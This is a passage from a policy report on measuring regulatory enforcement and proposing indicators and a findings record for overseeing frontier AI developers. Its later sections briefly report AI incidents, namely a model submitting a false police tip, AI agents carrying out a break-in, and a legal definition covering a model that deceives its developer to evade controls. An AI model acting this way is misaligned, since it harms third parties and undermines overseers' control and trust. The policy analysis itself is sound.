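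The method compares inspectors well but is less reliable for estimating how much all of them miss. Feinstein's model implied that examiners were worse at spotting false deductions than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein found this troubling and warned against relying too heavily on the absolute detection rates.

The IRS still uses the technique. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that using it raised the estimate of annual tax lost to individuals' underreporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion. This implies that examiners detected about 52% of what the best examiner would have found. The estimate is too low if even the best examiners miss certain schemes. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than regular examiners did. The estimate could be too high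 if the strictest examiners sometimes allege violations that didn't happen.

To use the method, a regulator has to record which inspector made each visit and have enough comparable cases for each inspector. The IRS generally requires at least 15 cases per examiner for each type of income, which will be harder to reach now that it has cut its yearly audit sample from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to about 4,000. The method is also harder to use when the best inspectors are sent to the worst firms, because the regulator can't easily tell whether a long list of findings reflects the inspector or the firm.

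### Inspecting the same place twice

A second inspection is a more direct check. Under US law, federal inspectors must follow up on at least 5% of the nursing homes that state agencies inspect each year. On some of these visits they only accompany the state team, which may work more carefully when watched. On others, called comparative inspections, a federal team does its own complete inspection within two months of the state's, so the two sets of findings can be compared.

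Allen's 2007 GAO testimony, *Nursing Home Reform*, reported results from 139 comparative inspections in California, Florida, New York, Ohio and Texas. GAO had chosen these states because their inspectors were citing far fewer homes for serious problems than before. Federal teams found serious problems that state inspectors had missed in 18% of the comparisons between March 2002 and December 2004, and in 11% between January 2005 and March 2007. Over the same years, the percentage of homes that state inspectors cited for serious problems rose in all five states.

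The rise in citations alone could mean that homes had become less afraid of sanctions. The fall in missed problems, from 18% to 11%, suggests that better detection explains at least part of the rise, but with so few inspections that fall could be due to chance.

The 11% is a share of all re-inspected homes, many of which had no serious problems, so it also doesn't measure the share of serious problems that state inspectors missed. Suppose federal teams re-inspect 100 homes, 20 of which the state cited, and find missed problems at 11 others. If all these findings are correct, state inspectors caught the problems at 20 of the 31 homes that had them, a detection rate of 65%. If the federal teams found missed problems at 18 other homes instead of 11, the rate would be 53%.

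Some problems may have begun after the state inspectors left. CMS made this less likely by shortening the average gap between the two inspections from 33 days to 26. It also increased comparative inspections of care from about ten a year before October 1998 to about 160 a year in fiscal years 2005 and 2006, which is still only about three per state.

Without second inspections, an auditor has to look for other evidence that inspectors are missing violations. For its 1998 audit, GAO reviewed 2 million FAA inspections from fiscal years 1990 through 1996 and found that about 96% resulted in no reports of problems. GAO doubted that this reflected near-universal compliance, partly because problems went unreported and partly because many inspections were not thorough or structured enough to detect much. The FAA's databases also didn't distinguish major violations from minor ones, so even a real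 change in the 96% figure would have been hard to interpret.

Another clue is where the FAA's enforcement cases come from. Of nearly 110,000 cases that inspectors opened in those years, 45% came from FAA inspections and 41% from reports by people outside the agency. If the share from outside reports rises while the number of inspections stays the same, inspectors may be missing more violations, or the agency may have made it easier to complain.

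### Reading the indicators together

An auditor can draw a conclusion about deterrence only by combining the enforcement record with evidence on detection and on firms' behavior that doesn't depend on routine inspections. Re-inspections, random inspections and comparisons between inspectors help measure detection. Injury rates and monthly discharge reports can show whether firms have changed their behavior.

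Violations can rise because complying has become more expensive, so even a real increase doesn't prove that deterrence has weakened. The case for weaker deterrence is stronger if the chance or size of a penalty fell before violations rose. The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination, assuming the cost of complying has stayed about the same.

| Movement in the record | Other evidence | Most likely explanation |
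|---|---|---|
| Findings rise and the penalty ratio falls | Re-inspections find fewer missed violations; injuries are steady | Better detection, not weaker deterrence |
| Findings rise and the penalty ratio falls | Detection is steady; injuries rise | Weaker deterrence |
| Findings and recurrence fall; the penalty ratio rises | Re-inspections find more missed violations | Worse detection, which weakens deterrence once firms notice |
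| Findings and penalties both fall | Detection is steady; injuries fall | Better compliance, not weaker deterrence |
| Recurrence rises and the escalation rate falls | Inspectors visit as often as before and use the same methods | Weaker deterrence |
| Recurrence rises | Inspectors visit past offenders more often; random inspections show no change | Targeting, not weaker deterrence |
| Total penalties are steady and the escalation rate falls | Detection is steady; more firms stay out of compliance | Weaker deterrence that the total hides |
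| Time to close falls, and findings return soon after closure | Inspectors verify fewer corrections | Closure on paper; deterrence weakens if firms learn that nobody checks |
| Several indicators jump at once | The regulator has just changed a definition; injuries are steady | A change in counting, not weaker deterrence |

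## What the record of AI enforcement shows so far

AI laws are new, and public auditors have examined few of the agencies that enforce them. One exception is the agency that enforces New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

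An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool. This bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer breaks the law by skipping the audit, doing it badly or failing to post the results.

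The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, a violation that lasts a year could cost an employer about $550,000, so a low maximum fine isn't what keeps the expected penalty small.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

From July 2023 through June 2025, the period the comptroller's auditors covered, DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

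The design resembles the federal re-inspections of nursing homes and gives a rough detection rate. If all 17 violations are real and include the one the city found, DCWP detected 6% of them. Some may be mistakes, since nobody has fully investigated them, but even if only five are real, including the city's, DCWP found only 20%.

Several of the 17 violations may belong to one company, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies also don't represent the city's employers, because they came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published bias audits. An employer that uses a hiring tool and publishes no audit can't appear in such a sample, although it may be committing the more serious violation, so DCWP probably detected an even smaller share of all violations.

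In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. That may explain why it reviewed so few companies, but it is a weaker excuse for the quality of the reviews, because staff did not use the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office, which had already advised on the rules.

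### Complaints that never reached the agency

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP, and told one caller to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online compliance guide, reports that operators routed 3 of 12 calls correctly and that there were two real complaints in two years. With only 12 calls, the true share of misrouted complaints could be between about 43% and 95%.

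In June 2025 Mayuga told the Council that DCWP had not received many complaints. The test calls show that a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. But misrouting doesn't fully explain the low number. If three-quarters of complaints were misrouted, the two that arrived imply only about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people. Presumably most rejected candidates never learn that software ranked them. They depend on the notice the law requires, so an employer that doesn't send one also makes a complaint less likely.

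Poor complaint records also make it impossible to measure the time to close. The city did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and its records lacked information on what people had complained about and how their cases ended.

The audit has too little data for a meaningful penalty ratio or recurrence rate. DCWP found one violation among the 32 companies, so the penalty ratio by count could only be 0% or 100%. Measuring recurrence requires a second inspection, and DCWP did not routinely check whether employers repeated their bias audits every year. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP rarely took enforcement action and did not follow up to make sure employers had fixed the problems.

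The comptroller's figures are therefore good evidence of weak detection, but they don't show how employers responded to it. Some may have complied anyway, and others may have assumed the city was checking. After December 2025, any employer that read the audit knew how little the city had found.

### New York City's response

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints from intake to enforcement, consult the technology office, and monitor whether employers do their annual bias audits.

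DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations the auditors had found, although it might review some of them. A full investigation would have shown how many were real. As long as DCWP waits for complaints, it has little basis for saying that noncompliance isn't widespread.

The agency has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), titled after one of Levine's public warnings to companies, reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and a research division. The agency's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)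 reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

More staff and public warnings may well lead employers to take the law more seriously. But they are not yet enforcement, and even formal notices had no detectable effect on the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied. Penalties under Local Law 144 would be much better evidence that the city's enforcement has changed. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

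The comptroller's other AI audit suggests that the promised improvements may take years. In 2023 the office criticized how city agencies manage their own use of AI and recommended changes. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out those recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report them voluntarily.

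### What frontier-AI laws put on record

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a different set of laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The EU's AI Act also covers these developers. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act as the governor's office described it at its signing in December 2025, and the EU's rules for the most capable models.

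| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | "Without undue delay" |
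| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public | Sent to the AI Office by companies that sign a voluntary code; they publish a summary only where necessary |
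| What the public learns about incidents | Anonymized totals every year from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | No regular report required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU rules come closest to an inspection. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate its models, and fine it for refusing or for giving incorrect or misleading answers. Each request should leave a dated entry, so an auditor with access could calculate how often companies answer late. Outsiders mostly can't, because the Act protects confidential business information.

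New York's RAISE Act sets a higher penalty for later violations, so the state will have to keep track of earlier ones, which would help anyone calculating a recurrence rate. The act will not produce any records until 2027.

California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to "large" ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Unlike Local Law 144, SB 53 sets no daily penalty, so a company that hides an incident for a year could argue that it has committed a single violation. If reporting the incident would have cost the company $5 million in lost business, a $1 million fine would not deter it from hiding the incident, even if the state were certain to find out.

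### What California publishes and what it keeps confidential

SB 53 creates some records that the public can check today. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An outsider can check whether a developer published a report for each release and whether it has revised its framework within the past year.

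Compliance with a developer's own framework is harder to check. A large developer can be penalized for breaking its framework, but it wrote the rules and can rewrite them. Suppose a company has promised outside testing before every release and is about to break that promise. If it first drops the promise and publishes a reason, it may avoid a violation. The number of violations would then stay low even though the company tests less. An auditor can at least see from the published revisions that the rule changed.

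Incident reports are confidential, and the law exempts developers' reports from public-records requests. Developers and members of the public submit them through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers use the same portal to send required summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer, so the developer can choose the deadlines that determine whether a summary is late.

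From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees who assess or manage these risks.

These totals will be hard to use as indicators. Five reported incidents could all have happened at one company, which would suggest a serious problem with repeat incidents, or at five different companies, in which case there might be no repeats. Naming the companies would solve this, but the law doesn't allow it in these reports.

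The total may also be close to zero because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

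The reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less than that, the number of reportable incidents could fall while the risk stays the same.

A federal rule could have a similar effect. California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and that rule would not have to require developers to report to California. If developers switched to it, California's total would fall even if they had just as many incidents.

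Late reports may be difficult to detect. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but the law requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. If a developer reports in June on an incident from March, the state needs to know when the developer discovered it to tell whether the report is late. The Office of Emergency Services could ask for that date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law affect AI governance well beyond the state.

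SB 53 doesn't require the state to inspect developers. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, and only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. A developer doesn't have to report what it did to fix the cause of an incident, although it may file an amended report.

California may soon go further. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September after alarm over incidents with rogue AI. The state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

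### A false police tip

Some of the most detailed records come from companies that disclose incidents themselves. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

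The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If it noticed after 55 days and reported five days later, its monitoring was slow, but it would not have broken a rule like California's 15-day limit. It would have broken such a rule if it noticed after five days and waited another 55 to report. The tip was probably not reportable under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. The public learned of the tip 10 to 14 weeks after it happened.

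The disclosure also records Anthropic's correction, which was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If an evaluation later led to another unintended action on a real website, an auditor could count it as a repeat and measure the time since the correction.

But comparing companies by their disclosures would be unfair. The public relies on developers to look for such incidents and admit them, much as the FAA relies on airlines to report their own mistakes. A company that discloses ten incidents may just be searching its logs more carefully than a company that discloses none.

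### An outside finding about a risk report

External reviews are closer to an inspector's finding. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to the company's internal data. METR said the report understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. An auditor can treat this as an open finding and track the company's response.

The first response is already hard to classify. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But it based this on progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An auditor could accept the filing as an answer and close the finding within weeks, or keep it open until the August report is corrected.

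METR is not a regulator and can't order a correction, so no official has to settle the question. An understatement also isn't necessarily a violation. SB 53 penalizes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions about the acceleration either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

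Reviews like this depend on the company's consent, so a company that refuses to give reviewers deep access will have fewer findings on its record than one that agrees.

### Which indicators can be calculated for frontier developers

As of December 2026, outsiders can calculate very few of the indicators for frontier developers, mainly intervals and repeats in cases that companies or reviewers have made public.

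| Indicator | Can an outsider calculate it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | No | Nobody routinely re-inspects developers or inspects them at random |
| Recurrence rate | Only by hand, from public disclosures and reviews | California's incident totals will not name companies |
| Escalation rate | No | SB 53 doesn't define when a case qualifies for stronger action |
| Penalty ratio | No | SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish the number of violations it finds |
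| Penalty reduction | Not yet | It needs cases with both a proposed and a final penalty |
| Time to close | For individual cases | Public accounts often omit the date of discovery or of a verified correction |
| Share of settlements without admission | Not yet | It needs a series of settled cases |

Court cases will fill some of these gaps, since complaints, judgments and many settlements are public. In an early case, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a break-in by the company's AI agents. The outcome will add one case to whichever of these measures it fits.

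One case is too few to estimate a rate, and with so few frontier developers, there will not be many more. If five cases qualified for stronger action and a regulator escalated none of them, the true chance of escalation could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave 28% for nine mines. For some years, an auditor will learn more from reading each case from discovery to correction than from any percentage.

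## How the indicators could be computed for AI oversight

A regulator could calculate most of the indicators that are missing for AI if it recorded about a dozen facts for every finding. The record proposed here is our own combination of the facts that auditors of mines, banks, airlines and nursing homes relied on and those they looked for but couldn't find.

### A minimum record for each finding

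Published proposals cover parts of this record, but nearly all concern incidents (harmful events) rather than findings that a developer broke a rule. Incident records can miss a skipped test that harmed no one and include harm that broke no rule. The proposals for general-purpose AI also differ in design and purpose and sometimes conflict, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

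*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, proposes 29 fields for incident reports. Seven are mandatory, including severity and type of harm. The date, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional, so a valid report could lack the facts an auditor needs to match it with an earlier one. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) includes fields for the version, the severity and the causes. The two public databases compared in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) list the developer and the date, but have no field for a penalty, a correction or an earlier incident.

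Two other proposals come closer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that links an incident's initial, follow-up and final reports under one ID. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives each required correction a deadline, a responsible manager and a follow-up check.

| Field | Indicator that depends on it | Closest field in these proposals |
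|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and version | Recurrence rate | Sidhu and colleagues (mandatory); Perset and colleagues (optional) |
| Requirement breached, and whether it comes from a law or the developer's own commitments | Penalty ratio | None |
| Severity | Escalation rate | Perset and colleagues (mandatory) |
| Who found the violation | Detection rate | Sidhu and colleagues (role of the person reporting) |
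| Dates of the violation, its discovery and the report | Share of reports that are late | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Deadline for correction; dates of the correction and its verification | Time to close | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
| Penalty proposed, imposed and collected | Penalty ratio; penalty reduction | None |
| Settlement, with or without an admission | No-admission share | None |
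| Reason for closing | Time to close | None |
| Links to earlier findings of the same kind | Recurrence rate; escalation rate | None |

Sidhu and colleagues also have the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. A regulator could add "redacted", so that an auditor can tell a withheld date from an unknown one.

Checking whether a report is late requires care with dates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code under the AI Act, gives a company between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, starting when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. But the only dates on the chapter's list of required facts are the start and end of the incident. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for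 serious incidents* (2025). Sidhu and colleagues note that the template includes a detection date, but even that may not be enough to tell whether a report is late. If a company notices a power failure on March 1 and learns on March 20 that its model helped cause it, a report on March 21 is on time, even if the recorded detection date is March 1.

Under the same chapter, an incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the risk, even if nobody else has checked them. Recording separate dates for correction and verification would avoid a dispute like the one over mine citations, where nobody could tell whether the operator was late to fix the problem or the inspector was late to check it.

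### When a successor model fails in the same way

Frontier developers replace their models within months, so the regulator may find an old problem in a new model. Suppose a developer has to monitor its AI agents, and inspectors find a gap in the monitoring of its first model. The developer closes the gap, but inspectors later find the same gap in the monitoring of its second model. If the regulator treats each model separately, it will record two first offenses instead of a repeat offense.

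Sidhu and colleagues list how to count recurring failures as an open problem. The European Commission allows a company to add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they happen within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but three incidents could then appear as one in a count of reports.

A regulator could count a finding as a repeat if the same developer has already breached the same requirement in the same way, in any model, within the past 24 months, unless the developer shows that the cause is different. The same failure in versions already in use when the regulator records a finding would be part of that finding. If the failure appears in a model released later, or returns after a verified correction, the regulator would open a new finding and link it to the old one.

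Each release starts a new entry, even if the old finding is still open, because the developer knew about the problem and decided to go ahead. CMS, the nursing home regulator, required the old finding to be closed first, so homes that left their violations uncorrected could escape an immediate sanction. Updates released to fix the problem before its deadline should be exempt, because otherwise the developer would have a reason to hold back a partial fix.

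This rule has two limitations. A developer that releases four models a year has four chances to repeat an unsolved problem, while a competitor with one release has one, so the regulator should publish the number of releases next to the number of repeats. The rule also works only for duties a developer can perform, such as testing, monitoring and reporting, because counting repeats of a failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent would measure the state of research.

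The exception for a different cause is the easiest part to abuse. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof because it knows its systems best, but it will be tempted to define each cause narrowly. Inspectors labeled nearly all of Boeing's 107 inspection and testing findings as isolated, and an AI regulator without enough technical staff could do the same.

### Twelve findings at four developers

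The following record is from a hypothetical regulator that has overseen four developers, A to D, for 24 months. A1 is developer A's first model. All findings are serious except the late incident reports, and all four fines came from settlements.

| No. | Model | Violation | Month recorded | Months until verified correction | Fine proposed | Final fine | Admission | Repeats no. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
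| 1 | A1 | Gap in agent monitoring | 1 | 3 | | | | |
| 2 | A1 | Late incident report | 3 | 2 | | | | |
| 3 | A2 | Gap in agent monitoring | 9 | 6 | $1.0m | $0.6m | No | 1 |
| 4 | A2 | Poorly secured model weights | 12 | Open for 12 | | | | |
| 5 | A3 | Gap in agent monitoring | 18 | Open for 6 | | | | 3 |
| 6 | B1 | Skipped safety test | 2 | 4 | $0.8m | $0.8m | Yes | |
| 7 | B1 | Late incident report | 7 | 1 | | | | |
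| 8 | B2 | Skipped safety test | 14 | 6 | $2.0m | $1.0m | No | 6 |
| 9 | C1 | Misleading risk report | 5 | 3 | | | | |
| 10 | C2 | Late incident report | 16 | 2 | | | | |
| 11 | D1 | Poorly secured model weights | 10 | 9 | $0.6m | $0.3m | No | |
| 12 | D1 | Late incident report | 22 | Open for 2 | | | | |

Suppose a second team independently inspects two of the developers to estimate the detection rate. It finds five violations, three of which the regulator had already recorded. For the escalation rate, a serious finding qualifies for stronger action if it is a repeat or stays uncorrected for more than six months. Stronger action means a fine larger than any imposed for the earlier finding.

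| Indicator | Definition for AI oversight | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Violations found by both teams ÷ violations found by the second team | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | 15–95% |
| Recurrence rate, by finding | Findings that repeat an earlier one in any model ÷ all findings | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% | 5–57% |
| Recurrence rate, by developer | Developers with a repeat ÷ developers inspected again after a finding | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 7–93% |
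| Escalation rate | Qualifying findings that led to stronger action ÷ all qualifying findings | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | 15–95% |
| Penalty ratio, by count | Findings with a fine ÷ all findings | 4 ÷ 12 = 33% | 10–65% |
| Penalty ratio, in money | Final fines ÷ all findings | $2.7m ÷ 12 = $225,000 | |
| Penalty reduction | 1 − final fines ÷ proposed fines | 1 − 2.7 ÷ 4.4 = 39% | |
| Time to close | Share of findings still open six months after the regulator recorded them | 28% | |
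| No-admission share | Settlements without an admission ÷ all settlements | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% | 19–99% |

The recurrence rate depends on the rule for successor models. It is 25% under the rule above. If only a second failure in the same model counted, it would be 0%, because all three repeats involve a successor. If any earlier finding at the same developer counted, it would be 67%.

The nine closed findings took an average of four months, but this leaves out developer A's poorly secured weights, which have been a known problem for a year. The survival curve includes them. One finding closed after one month, two after two months, two after three, one after four and two after six, so the share still open at six months is

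S(6) = 11/12 × 9/11 × 6/8 × 5/6 × 3/5 = 28%

The denominator drops from 11 to 8 after the second month because two findings closed and finding 12 had been open for only two months at the time of the audit. If the developer in finding 3 reported its correction after two months and the regulator took four more to verify it, the record would show that the regulator caused most of the delay.

Both qualifying findings without a fine, numbers 4 and 5, are at developer A. Finding 5 is only six months old and may still lead to a fine, so an auditor might leave it out and report an escalation rate of 75%. If all three open findings led to fines, the penalty ratio would rise from 33% to 58%. The penalty reduction depends mostly on finding 8 and would be 29% without it.

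At a detection rate of 60%, the average fine per actual violation is about $135,000, ignoring delay. If skipping a safety test brings a model to market early enough to earn an extra $5 million, even the million-dollar fine for B's second offense would not deter the violation. The $135,000 estimate depends on the detection rate, which may be too high because both teams may miss well-hidden violations. The rate is also uncertain because there are only five violations to compare, so the 12 on record could be nearly all of the actual violations or fewer than one in six.

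### Two repeats in five findings

Two of developer A's five findings are repeats, which gives a recurrence rate of 40%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 85%. The chance of two or more repeats in five findings would be about 2.5% if A's true rate were 5%, and the chance of two or fewer would be about the same if it were 85%. The observed rate is therefore compatible with a developer that rarely repeats a violation and with one that nearly always does.

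The other developers have one repeat in seven findings (14%), but the difference from A's 40% could easily be chance. If the three repeats were spread at random over the 12 findings, A would have at least two of them 36% of the time. An auditor would need about 92 findings to reduce the margin of error around A's 40% to ten percentage points, which would take 37 years at A's pace. These calculations treat the findings as independent, although finding 5 may have the same underlying cause as findings 1 and 3.

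### Cases, pooling and deadlines

Reading A's three monitoring findings in order is more informative than the 40%. The gap appeared in three successive models, and the third finding came after a $600,000 fine and three months after the regulator verified the second correction. A reviewer could find out what A changed each time, whether the fix carried over to the next model, who approved the release, and what better monitoring would have cost. It would be good evidence of weak deterrence if engineers had asked for a fix and managers had refused because of the cost, while a fix that was tried and failed would be evidence of a technical problem.

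Pooling findings across developers makes the rates only slightly more precise here, since three repeats in 12 still leave an interval of 5% to 57%. A pooled rate can also hide one bad developer among three good ones. It is more useful for judging the regulator, whose decisions affect every developer.

Regulators could also pool their records. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the two states could combine their counts after removing incidents that developers reported to both. The EU defines a serious incident differently, so adding its cases would mix different kinds of incident. Pooled totals would also omit incidents that the laws don't cover. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI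 agents' break-in. Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

A fixed deadline doesn't require calculating a rate. Suppose the regulator had to either fine a developer or publish its reasons for not doing so whenever a serious finding remained uncorrected after six months. In the example, this rule would have forced a decision on D's poorly secured weights in month 16 and on A's in month 18. The FDIC's written explanations and the PCAOB's 12-month publication rule work similarly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an audit's restrictions stay in place until auditors verify the correction, so the developer loses by waiting. Inspectors could still undermine a deadline by closing findings that haven't been corrected, which is another reason to record who verified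 each correction and how.

### Who could calculate the figures

The regulator is the obvious choice to compute the indicators because it creates most of the enforcement record. It needs the legal power to demand documents from developers and enough technical staff to judge whether two failures have the same cause. But the indicators would measure its own enforcement, so it has a reason to define terms in ways that make the results look better.

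A public auditor, such as a state auditor or an inspector general, could calculate every indicator except the detection rate if it had the regulator's complete files, including confidential incident reports and findings that managers changed or deleted. The detection rate requires a second inspection by people with technical skills that few audit offices have.

An independent evaluator could do that inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors access to logs, the history of how a model was built, records of decisions, and relevant staff, with prompt answers to follow-up questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews ranging from one that covers policies and organization charts to one that also covers monitoring systems and code. The narrower review could establish that a developer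 has a monitoring policy, but only the broader one could verify that A had closed the gap in its monitoring.

Corrections take months, so an evaluator also has to return to check on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes evaluators who work inside a developer continuously, with the same access as the company's own risk staff, and who follow up on corrections. Developers would publish their planned responses and progress. An outsider could then calculate the time to correction without seeing anything confidential, but would have to rely on the developer's own account unless the evaluators also published theirs.

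Developers can still refuse such access. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two California laws on AI auditors. One creates state-approved verification organizations, with criteria due by May 1, 2027. The other creates a mandatory registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. Governor Newsom's September order asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors. Until a law requires audits, an evaluator's figures will cover only developers that agree to be audited, and these may well be the more careful ones.

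### Objections

The number of firms will remain small. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Anonymizing statistics on so few firms gives little protection, because competitors can often guess which one had the violation. But a small industry also helps deterrence, because every frontier developer will probably hear of a fine against another. Many of the small Oregon companies that did not respond to enforcement elsewhere had not heard of it.

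Even with a good rule for repeats, fast model turnover can distort the time it takes to close findings. A developer may withdraw a model before anyone has verified the correction. If the regulator then closes the finding as corrected, its time to close improves even if nothing was fixed. The regulator should record the model as withdrawn and keep the finding open until it has checked the successor for the same problem.

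Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing the figures than to the inspections behind them. Dates, severity and fines reveal little about how a model works, so a regulator can publish them and keep the technical cause confidential. A public auditor would then need to see the unredacted cause to confirm that a violation is a repeat. Inspections carry more risk, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, limiting what each can see and logging the files they open. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report on the continuing dispute over how much to publish.

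Many of the promises that developers make are voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty, so including them would distort the penalty ratio. If four of the eight findings without a fine concerned voluntary promises, the ratio for legal requirements would be 50%, not 33%. The recurrence rate and the time to close are still meaningful for voluntary promises that an outsider can check, but developers have not always made such promises. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

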